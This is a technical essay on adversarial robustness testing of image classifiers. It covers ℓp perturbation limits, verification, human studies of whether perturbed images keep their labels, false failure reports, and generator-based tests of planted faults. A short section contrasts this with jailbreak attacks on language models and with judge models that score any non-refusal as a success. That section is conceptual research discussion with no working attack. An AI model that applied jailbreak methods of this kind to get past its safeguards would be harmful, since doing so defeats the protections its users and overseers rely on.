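In July 2026, the leading network for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and labelled 93.6% of the unaltered images correctly. For about 18% of the images, it labelled the original correctly but AutoAttack could change its answer. In 2017, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8% at the same ε, against a single search, and scored 87.3% on unaltered images. These results can be compared only because researchers kept using 8/255, which gives the next researcher a good reason to use it too, even if nobody can show that it is the right limit.

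The ranking for this ball contains no network from after 2024. It also leaves out how much accuracy networks lose in exchange for robustness, which is Bunzel's main complaint. The best ordinary network labels 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust one. Across all 98 networks, the average gap is 12.0 points. It falls to 7.6 when Bunzel compares each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, so part of the 12.0-point gap comes from design rather than training.

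The wish for comparable scores explains robustness researchers' choice of perturbation limits better than it explains tool designers' choices. DLFuzz, DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and DeepConcolic measure and limit changes in different ways, so the failure counts from two of these tools may not be comparable even if both tools stay close to their seed inputs.

### Boxes for verifiers

A formal verifier needs an exact description of the inputs it has to cover. An ℓ∞ ball gives a range for each pixel value, from *xᵢ* − ε to *xᵢ* + ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Together, these ranges form a box with one dimension for each pixel value.

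The simplest verifiers carry such ranges through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.5, where *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible value is

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4,

and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4. The verifier does this for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the network answers "cat" throughout the box. The ranges tend to come out too wide, because this calculation treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently. More elaborate verifiers keep track of how the neurons depend on one another.

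Nobody can write a comparable list of ranges that covers all photographs of cats. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on language models, that clear bounds on the perturbation let researchers build certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. In the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, tools try to prove properties such as a network giving the same answer everywhere in a ball.

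Verification probably did more to keep the ℓp ball in use than to establish it, since the early papers chose their norms to search for adversarial examples. The ball is a convenience in verification too, because a proof still relies on the assumption that perturbed inputs keep the original input's label.

### Attackers outside the ball

Many papers on defences justify the ℓp ball by saying that invisible perturbations threaten the security of real systems. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with nearly the same rules, in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example.

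Their own examples involve attackers with more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing anything about neural networks.

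An attacker may be able to fool a network without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the network gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make it easier. By Bunzel's figures, the leading defended network on CIFAR-10 is wrong on 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended network.

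Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations. They changed only background pixels more than two steps away from the strokes, so the digit stayed readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Raising ε enough to cover these changes would not have been a sensible remedy, because the larger ball would also have contained images of other digits.

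This is a strong criticism of the claim that robustness inside the ball makes a system secure. It is a weaker argument against using the ball in testing, because a tester looking for wrong answers doesn't have to imitate an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues criticize papers with a security motive and accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations.

### A minimum requirement

Goodfellow disagreed with part of the argument and explained why in a separate passage of the same paper. An ordinary test set may not represent the conditions in which people use a network, and an attacker cares how easy errors are to find and repeat, as well as how common they are. Developers should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attack. In one comparison, a more robust network was worth choosing over an undefended one only if attackers limited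 to the ball were present at least 7.1% of the time.

A more general reply is that a good classifier should give the same label to two images that look the same to everyone, whether or not an attacker is involved. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares networks with people and notes that small perturbations can often reduce a network to random guessing, even on tasks where it normally does better than people. On this view, robustness is a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. Rando and colleagues similarly describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient.

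The reply is convincing for changes that nobody can see, so testers have a reason to care about failures inside a very small ball. It becomes less convincing as ε grows, because a network only has to keep its answer where the correct label stays the same. At 8/255, or at 0.3 for MNIST, someone has to check that the label stays the same, even though many researchers use these limits.

Researchers also disagree about whether progress inside the ℓp ball helps outside it. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best defences trained directly for the ℓp score and did not seem to generalise to other kinds of attack. To explain why ℓp robustness still matters, RobustBench's organisers cite mostly later studies, including some on resistance to perturbations not used in training. The toy problem may therefore have been more useful than it looked in 2018, though this doesn't show that its limits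 on perturbations are the right ones.

### The contrast with language models

Rando and colleagues argue that the early problems with image classifiers were well defined, and that the problems researchers now study in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. For an image classifier, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 and succeeds if the label becomes wrong. Researchers needed a limit because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, and they used an ℓp norm as a stand-in for visual similarity.

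A jailbreak is a text that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Such content is unwanted whatever the user wrote, so the text doesn't have to stay close to a seed input and has no natural limit. People still find better attacks by hand than automatic searches do. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. As test oracles, they raise false alarms, which the ℓp ball avoids if its labels are right.

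Rando and colleagues report the objection that researchers have only moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that attacks on vaguely defined problems can be worth demonstrating when the possible harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, like the earlier problem of ℓp-bounded perturbations, although they acknowledge that a decade of research has not solved even that one.

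## Whether the label survives the perturbation

At the limits researchers normally use, most images in an ℓp ball keep the seed's label. The exceptions matter disproportionately because a search for failures tends to find them. In one study of attacked photographs, the label was no longer correct for about 28% of the images that counted as failures.

### Choosing ε

Designers usually pick an ε that seems small enough to make the perturbation nearly imperceptible. By that standard, 8/255 is too large. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a trial in which people tried to identify perturbed images. They did badly when ε was small, but they succeeded most of the time from 4/255 upwards and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Testers therefore can't defend a limit of 8/255 by saying that the perturbation is imperceptible. The trial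 doesn't show that labels change at 8/255, because a picture of a dog with visible noise still shows a dog.

What matters for the label is how far an image is from the nearest image of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this distance for an image *x* as

ε\*(*x*) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which *O*(*x* + Δ) is a label other than *O*(*x*).

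ε\*(*x*) is the distance from *x* to the nearest image in another category, so a ball around *x* with a smaller radius ε contains no image from another category. Nobody can compute ε\*(*x*), because that would require knowing the correct label of every nearby image. The definition also ignores images that people can't label at all, so even a ball with a radius smaller than ε\*(*x*) can contain them.

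The safe distance differs between images. Suppose a 224-by-224 colour photograph shows a distant bird that covers 17 by 17 pixels, and each of its 867 values differs from the sky behind it by 0.1. Painting the bird over with sky takes an ℓ2 perturbation of

√867 × 0.1 ≈ 2.9,

which is within the limit of 3 that is typical for ImageNet. A bird that fills the frame would easily survive any change of that size.

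A smaller ε rules out perturbations that would change the distant bird's label, but it also rules out harmless changes to other images. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one, a pineapple has replaced the bird, and in the other, barely visible random noise covers the picture. Both are at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original, so any ℓ2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

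Testers could improve on ℓp norms by finding a distance that fits human judgement better, but constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for distances they call aligned with the oracle, under which every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could take one labelled example of each category and give every new image the label of the nearest example. These labels would always be right, so the distance would itself supply the missing oracle.

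### Distances between labelled images

The best evidence for the usual limits comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's categories.

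| Dataset | ε in typical experiments | Smallest distance between two training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

These figures required excluding a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated pairs and two noisy images.

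The distances between differently labelled images are all more than twice ε, so the balls around two such images never overlap. This remains true for MNIST at the more common limit of 0.3, since 2 × 0.3 is less than 0.737, but not for the training images at 0.4. Yang and colleagues also prove that when categories are separated this way, some classifier can be both accurate and constant within every ball.

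Separation guarantees that a perturbed image won't be given two conflicting labels, but the one label it gets may still be wrong. The nearest CIFAR-10 training image with a different label may be 0.212 away, but the nearest possible image with a different label could be much closer, and a test generator produces images that are not in the dataset. Yang and colleagues say that they measured existing training and test images and could not determine the distribution behind them. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) interprets the result as a minimum distance between real-world objects of different classes, which is a broader claim than the measurements support.

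An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 can also reflect a small difference between images, because a single pixel that differs by 54 of the 255 steps of brightness is enough to produce it. Two photographs of the same cat, taken a second apart, could easily differ by more. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image in a well-separated dataset can still be closer to an image of another category than to images of its own.

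Measured separation has not been a good guide to choosing ε for training either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived an ε from the distance between classes and compared it with the ε that gave the best overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best value was less than a fifth of the derived one.

### Digits that change inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the images that such measurements leave out, using MNIST. Their search under ℓ0 works as follows:

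1. Take a test image, for example an 8.
2. Find the training image with a different label that resembles it most, allowing small shifts and rotations. Suppose this is a 3.
3. Compute the pixel differences between the two images and group them into clusters.
4. Apply some of the clusters to the 8, looking for the smallest change that makes it a 3.

Under ℓ∞, the researchers used a simpler version that let each pixel change by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

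They then mixed the results with unaltered digits and showed them to 40 people, who labelled 100 images each. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Limit on the change | Label changed, automatic search | Label changed, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
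| ℓ0, with a median of 25 pixels in successful cases | 55% | not reported separately |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

DeepConcolic and Mądry et al. both used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and DeepConcolic's ℓ0 limit of 100 pixels is four times the change that typically sufficed here. The argument about ink doesn't hold at 0.3, where a black background pixel can become dark grey and a white stroke can fade to 70% of its brightness. These changes are sometimes enough to weaken one digit and faintly draw another.

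These percentages are lower bounds on how many balls contain an image of a different digit, because a failed attempt doesn't show that no such image exists. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the automatic search missed many of them. The percentages don't estimate how often a test generator reports a false failure, because Tramèr and colleagues were trying to change people's answers, while a generator tries to change the network's.

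The evidence for colour photographs comes from other studies, most of which used changes larger than 8/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet category. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people. People usually don't see anything meaningful in random noise of the same size, so the risk to the label depends on the perturbation's pattern as well as its size.

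### Attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels survive perturbations of up to 8/255. They had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time, but AutoAttack still found a misclassified image within that distance of 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images, and the three researchers also labelled the originals.

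The researchers accepted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this lenient rule, 727 of the 2,629 images (28%) were invalid. Riccio and Tonella would count some of those images as valid because they clearly show another of the listed categories. In 39% of the 727, most labellers agreed with the network rather than the original label, so the network was probably right about what the picture showed. The remaining images did not clearly show anything.

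The study also estimates that people would average 90.46% accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images, assuming they would correctly label the 7,371 that the network got right. This implies that they were right on about 1,675 (64%) of the 2,629 images the network got wrong. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the human average to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Robustness scores at this limit therefore understate how well networks do, since no network should give the old label to a picture that now shows something else. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from several hundred training runs and found that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power researchers used.

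The three labellers were a small and not very independent group because they all came from the research team, as the team acknowledges. CIFAR-10 images are also blurry to begin with, and the labellers made some errors on the originals. But their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and it fell by at least 21% for each of them. Blur in the originals can't explain most of a drop that large.

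Whether the label survives also depends on the network under test. A search against an ordinary network can stop at a tiny, meaningless perturbation, but a robust network resists those, so the search has to produce something that looks more like another object. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily. The 28% is therefore probably too high for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but it may be about right for the networks that developers most want to test at 8/255.

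*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar examples from CIFAR-100. Both the network and most human observers classified a perturbed image of a house as a road, and people consistently saw a perturbed image of a sea as a mountain. Both perturbations were within 8/255. The observers were attending a lecture and chose from a short list of categories, so their answers are evidence that such images exist but not of how common they are.

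### Five generators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella's study is the most direct check on testing tools, because it asks people about the failures that the tools themselves produced. They compared five generators:

- DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixel values. The researchers modified DeepXplore to test one network instead of comparing several.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative network. Sinvad changes the compact internal representation, or latent space, from which the network produces an image. Feature Perturbations is the method of Dunn and colleagues, which alters the output of the network's early layers.
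- DeepJanus converts a digit into a set of curves, moves the points that control them, and converts the result back into pixels.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and every tool except DeepJanus produced 20 for ImageNet. To keep the work manageable, Riccio and Tonella used seeds from one category per dataset, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and pizza for ImageNet. They recruited 220 people through Mechanical Turk, two for each image. For ImageNet, people could choose pizza, the network's answer, another real object or no real object. Every survey also contained an easy image, and they discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong.

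The table shows the share of images that people judged valid, followed by the share of those valid images that kept the seed's label. Both shares leave out images on which the two people disagreed about validity.

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
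| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Pixel changes preserved labels well on MNIST and ImageNet. On SVHN, half of DLFuzz's valid images did not keep their label, even though DLFuzz is meant to make changes too small to see. SVHN's house numbers are small, blurred and sometimes cropped with a neighbouring digit in view, so some seeds may have been hard to read before DLFuzz altered them.

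The numbers look worse when the excluded images are counted. Of DLFuzz's 100 reported failures on SVHN, people disagreed about whether 27 were valid and rejected 3. Only 35 of the other 70 still showed a 5, so the tester can be reasonably sure of only those 35. The corresponding figure is 41 for DeepXplore, 28 for Feature Perturbations, 6 for Sinvad and 4 for DeepJanus.

Generative tools can easily produce a convincing image with the wrong label. Sinvad's house numbers were mostly valid, but it had usually turned the 5 into another digit. On ImageNet, the two people agreed about only 10 of its 20 images and accepted 6. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad moves into unfamiliar parts of the latent space, whereas Feature Perturbations keeps the generative network's internal values within the range seen in training. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports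 that people confirmed 44% of a generative tool's MNIST failures, and 80% after its developers restricted it in a similar way.

Dunn and colleagues had reported that about 80% of their own method's images kept their labels, between the 46% and the 100% that Riccio and Tonella found. Dunn and colleagues considered this high enough to reveal faults, but it falls short of their own definition of a similarity constraint, which requires every permitted change to preserve the label.

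The study used only 20 ImageNet images per tool, so even where 19 kept their label, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. Fives and pizzas may not be typical seeds. The two pixel-changing tools also did not stay inside a strict ball, and DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, which would prevent this, but the results of Bartoldson and colleagues show that such a limit is not enough on its own.

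A more recent comparison of tools by Mzoughi and colleagues does not update these figures, because it measured how natural the images looked using an automatic similarity score and the size of the perturbation. Neither measure shows whether people would still give the same label.

### Automated validators

DAIV and SelfOracle both reject an image if a network rebuilds it too badly, but they choose the cut-off differently.

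Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, designed DAIV to learn its cut-off from a second dataset of images that are clearly outside the task. For a digit classifier, these can be pictures of clothes. The tester tries many cut-offs on the digits and the clothes, and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

*F* = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*),

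where *P* is the share of accepted images that are really digits and *R* is the share of digits that DAIV accepts. SelfOracle doesn't need the clothes. It fits a curve to the rebuilding errors for ordinary training images, and the tester chooses what share of such images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella set this share at 0.01%.

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, and judged an average of 42% of them invalid. This figure is probably too high, at least for handwritten digits. When Riccio and Tonella ran DAIV on DLFuzz's MNIST images, it rejected 59 that both human assessors had accepted, and SelfOracle rejected none of them.

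The overall agreement of 78% between validators and people is an average of six results. DAIV agreed with people on 67% of MNIST images, 70% of SVHN images and 87% of ImageNet images, and SelfOracle on 83%, 76% and 87%. The ImageNet results are the highest but the least informative, because a validator that accepts every image will agree with people on all the images they accept.

Neither validator receives the seed's label, so even perfect agreement about validity would not show whether the perturbed image kept that label. A 5 that Sinvad has turned into a clear 1 resembles the 1s in the training data, so a validator can accept it as valid. Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers, including the many that no longer showed a 5.

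Newer validators come closer to human judgement. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a network on people's validity judgements from Riccio and Tonella's study. The network was up to 14% more accurate than the best of six alternatives, which included language models that can read images, but it predicts only whether an image is valid, not whether its label is preserved. *XMutant* (2025) combines SelfOracle with human assessors, who check the label separately.

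Comparing the altered image with its original is more promising. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes 13 measures of similarity between the two and trains a classifier to decide whether the alteration is acceptable. When the classifier is unsure, a person judges the pair, and that judgement becomes new training data. The method averaged 97% accuracy on two datasets, one of which contains photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial snow, fog and rain. Ghobari and colleagues warn that cut-offs chosen for one dataset may not work on another, so a tester with a new task needs some new human judgements.

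Another approach is to check whether the expected answer still holds. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, where even a small edit to the picture or the wording can change the right answer. Before receiving the output under test, a separate model checks whether the edited input keeps the original answer. It confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures, and people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed ones. A tester who skipped this step would have reported the other 18.3% as failures too.

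### Rare label changes and false reports

A tool can preserve the label in almost every image and still produce mostly false reports. Suppose it generates 1,000 images, and 50 of them no longer have the seed's label. The network reads all 50 correctly, and it is wrong on 2% of the other 950, which is 19 images. The tool compares every answer with the seed's label, so it reports

50 + 19 = 69 failures,

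of which only 19, or 28%, are real. The label survived in 95% of the images, but 72% of the reports are false.

More generally, let *c* be the share of images whose label changed and *e* the network's error rate on the rest. If the network reads all the changed images correctly, the share of reports that are real is

(1 − *c*)*e* / ((1 − *c*)*e* + *c*).

With *c* fixed at 5%, a more accurate network gives the tester less reliable reports:

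| Error rate on images that kept their label | Real failures per 1,000 images | False reports per 1,000 images | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 28% |
| 0.5% | about 5 | 50 | 9% |

This is the usual problem of testing for something rare. For a network with a 2% error rate, *c* would have to fall to about 0.2% before 90% of the reports were real. To confirm a rate that low, people would have to check thousands of images.

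The calculation requires the share of changed labels among all generated images. Riccio and Tonella, like Bartoldson and colleagues, looked only at misclassified images. Their percentages are already shares of the reported failures, so the formula does not apply to them. DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN means that half of its valid reported failures were false, not that half of all its generated images had changed labels.

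The example treats the 1,000 images as if the tool had picked them without regard to the network's answers. Real generators keep altering an image until the network stops giving the seed's label. There are two ways to get there: the network can make a mistake, or the picture can start to show something else. The search can't tell them apart, because both lower the network's confidence in the old label. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the images it tries has a changed label. A search that tries 500 images per seed would meet at least one such image for

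1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of the seeds, if the images were independent of one another. They aren't, and a gradient search may do better or worse than this. On a good network it will often do worse, because the easy mistakes are gone and changing the picture is the main way left to change the answer. In an earlier study that Riccio and Tonella mention, the failures that a generator found in a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those it found in a poor one.

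False reports are only half of the problem. If the label has changed and the network still gives the old one, the network is wrong and the test passes. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the borrowed label is then neither complete nor sound as an oracle:

| What the altered image shows | Network's answer | Verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| the seed's label | the seed's label | pass | nothing |
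| the seed's label | another label | failure | nothing |
| another label | that other label | failure | false alarm: the oracle is incomplete |
| another label | the seed's label | pass | miss: the oracle is unsound |
| nothing from the task's labels | any label | pass or failure | no answer could have been correct |

In the example, all 50 errors are false alarms. If the network had instead given those 50 images the seed's label, the tool would have reported the 19 real failures and no false alarms, but it would have missed 50 other failures. The tester could not have known this from the results.

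Robust networks are especially prone to these misses because their training rewards them for keeping the seed's label throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues tested several networks on the digits that people had relabelled after changes of at most 0.3. An ordinary network gave the new, correct label to 33% of them, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of this size got none right.

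The experiments also included a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that an automatic search produced at that limit, the network's answer matched the original label 96 times, so a test that reused the original labels would have passed those 96. People saw a different digit in 37 of the 100, so at least 33 of the passes would have been wrong. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time.

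## What tests inside an ℓp ball cannot find

For a seed *x* with correct label *y*, a test inside an ℓp ball checks a single property:

*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Dunn and colleagues point out that such tests can expose only faults that change the network's answer somewhere in the ball around one of the seeds. Even a proof that the answer stays the same throughout every ball would not reveal a fault that shows up only in other images.

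### How little fits inside the ball

Take a 224-by-224 colour image whose left half is black and whose right half is white. If the edge between them moves one pixel to the left, 224 pixels turn from black to white, so 224 × 3 = 672 values change by 1. The ℓ2 size of this change is

√672 ≈ 25.9,

more than eight times the usual limit of 3. Its ℓ∞ size is 1, the largest possible.

An ℓ2 limit of 3 would let the edge move in only three of the 224 rows. The whole edge could move only if its two sides differed in brightness by at most 3/25.9 ≈ 0.12, or about 30 of the 255 steps. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would reduce that to 8 steps. Most edges in photographs are shorter and softer than this one, but a photograph has many edges, and moving the camera shifts them all.

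A larger ε would not solve the problem. Dunn and colleagues note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 22 can change an image's correct label, so a ball large enough to include the image with the moved edge could also include an image of a different object.

Other everyday changes are even larger. The table gives rough sizes for a 224-by-224 photograph. Dunn and colleagues give 16/255, or about 0.06, as the typical ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet.

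| Change | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| A full-height black-white edge moves by one pixel | 25.9 | 1 |
| An animal filling a quarter of the picture gets greener fur (green values rise by 0.3) | 33.6 | 0.3 |
| The light fades (every value falls by 0.2) | 77.6 | 0.2 |
| A new background fills half the picture (its values change by 0.5) | 137 | 0.5 |

Changes of position, pose, background, weather and texture therefore nearly always move an image outside the ball. Networks often make mistakes when these features change. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes how networks learn shortcuts from the background, the lighting, the pose or other objects in the picture. A shortcut gives the right answer on the training images but fails when the feature and the correct label no longer occur together. Several conditions can also change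 at once. According to *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), brightness shifts, motion blur and noise rarely occur alone in driving and medical imaging.

The ball also excludes valid images that don't resemble any seed. Riccio and Tonella warn that pixel-changing generators may miss many valid regions that they can't reach from their seeds. If none of the seeds shows a cat from behind, small pixel changes won't produce that view.

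### Changing an image from inside a generator

Dunn and colleagues designed their method to make such changes automatically. They use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator, BigGAN, takes a label and a list of random numbers and produces a 512-by-512 image with that label. It has 18 layers. The early layers mostly determine which objects appear and how they are arranged, and the later ones determine materials, edges and colours.

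The method changes the outputs of the first six layers:

1. Choose a label, such as "palace", and random numbers, and generate a seed image.
2. Choose a wrong label as the target, such as "castle".
3. Add a list of numbers *p* to the outputs of the first six layers. All of them start at 0.
4. Let the remaining layers turn the result into an image, and run the network under test on it.
5. Compute how the network's answer depends on *p*, by following the gradient back through both networks, and adjust *p* to favour "castle".
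6. Repeat from step 4 until the network prefers "castle" by a chosen margin *c*.

In step 5, the search lowers

*L*(*p*) = (highest score of any label except the target) − (score of the target) + *c*,

and it succeeds when *L* is below 0. A test took 0.8 minutes on average.

The expected answer is still the label of the unperturbed image. Dunn and colleagues assume that the image still shows a palace as long as the ℓ2 size of *p* stays small. Their ball limits changes inside the generator instead of changes to the pixels, and a small change inside the generator can cause a large visible change. For example, moving a dog across a lawn changes many pixels, but the picture still shows a dog.

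*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the method, includes an example in which all the layers could change. A network classifies an image of a volcano as "goldfish" after the sky darkens, lava erupts and a rocky outcrop appears in the foreground.

To check that the new tests lie outside the ball, Dunn and colleagues measured the pixel distances between 1,000 seeds and the tests made from them. Every test was well beyond the typical limits for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance. Many had an ℓ∞ distance close to 1, because at least one pixel value had changed by almost its full range. The ℓ2 comparison is somewhat unfair because the images are so large, but the ℓ∞ comparison doesn't depend on image size.

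### Eight planted faults

Dunn and colleagues planted eight faults, including the palace and castle fault, each in a separate network. They generated 200 tests per network, 100 starting from each of the two labels. They looked at every test and counted those in which the planted feature had noticeably changed in the expected direction. For instance, if a palace had become a "castle", they checked whether the sky had become cloudier.

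| What the network was meant to learn | Tests showing it, first label to second | Tests showing it, second label to first |
|---|---|---|
| "alp" if the colours are strong, "volcano" if they are dull | 94% | 88% |
| "palace" if the sky is clear, "castle" if it is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| "wolf" on snow, "husky" on grass | 68% | 36% |
| "orange" with leaves, "lemon" without | 69% | 11% |
| "screen" if switched on, "monitor" if off | 48% | 32% |
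| "German shepherd" with its tongue in, "golden retriever" with its tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| "screwdriver" if it slopes down, "ballpoint pen" if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| "coffee mug" with the handle on the right, "cup" with the handle on the left | 15% | 16% |

Dunn and colleagues suggest that the rates may be low because a network learned some other feature that happened to accompany the planted one, or because the generator is bad at making the change. BigGAN rarely draws lemons surrounded by leaves, which would explain why only 11% of the tests that started from a lemon showed the fault.

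The high rates are convincing, since a tester who sees the sky cloud over in about 70% of tests will suspect that the fault involves the sky. The low rates are harder to interpret because the experiment didn't include a network without the fault for comparison. The generator changes many things at once, so a mug's handle might switch sides in 15% of tests on any network. The researchers also judged the images themselves, knowing which feature to look for. They acknowledge that this is somewhat subjective, and they published many of the images so that readers can check.

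The method also found failures in an unmodified network, EfficientNet-B4, which was among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers at the time. It produced at least 200 failing tests for every pair of labels. No simple feature, such as a cloudy sky, explained the failures, so a tester would learn from these tests that the network fails but not why.

### Whether other methods would have found nothing

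Dunn and colleagues write that their detection rates are well above 0%, "which is the value for existing methods". They inferred the 0% from the size of the ball and did not measure it by running a pixel-changing tool on the eight networks. They reasoned that a fault concerning a visible feature shows up only when that feature visibly changes, which pixel tests don't allow.

For most of the eight faults, this is a good argument. No perturbation of ℓ∞ size 16/255 can turn snow into grass or make a dog stick out its tongue. A pixel test would probably still make the palace network output "castle", since ordinary networks are easy to fool with faint noise. The tester would have found a real failure, but nothing in the picture would indicate that the sky was involved.

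The argument is weakest for colour saturation, the fault with the highest detection rates. A muted blue pixel might have red, green and blue values of 128, 140 and 152. Raising the red value by 12 steps and lowering the blue value by 12 would turn the pixel grey, and both changes are within the limit of 16 steps. A gradient search could therefore remove the colour from a fairly dull photograph of a mountain without leaving the ball. Only an experiment could show whether it would do so or produce meaningless noise instead.

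Dunn and colleagues go too far when they also apply the 0% figure to tests that change a fixed feature chosen in advance, such as fog. Their own survey of such tests includes colour changes, which could reveal the saturation fault. It also includes rotations, and a quarter turn makes a downward-sloping screwdriver slope upward. Mirroring the picture does the same and also moves a mug's handle to the other side. None of these changes affects the correct label. For the two faults that the generator found least often, a mirror image would probably be the better test.

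However, the simple tests work only if somebody thinks of them. A tester who suspects that the network relies on the handle can mirror the picture, but the generator can find the fault without anyone suspecting it. The planted faults therefore support the narrower claim that the method can find visible faults that nobody thought to look for, most of which lie outside the ball.

### Whether the same repair fixes both

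Two methods can produce different images and still reveal the same underlying fault. To test whether theirs did, Dunn and colleagues tried to repair the network with adversarial training and checked whether this fixed both kinds of failure.

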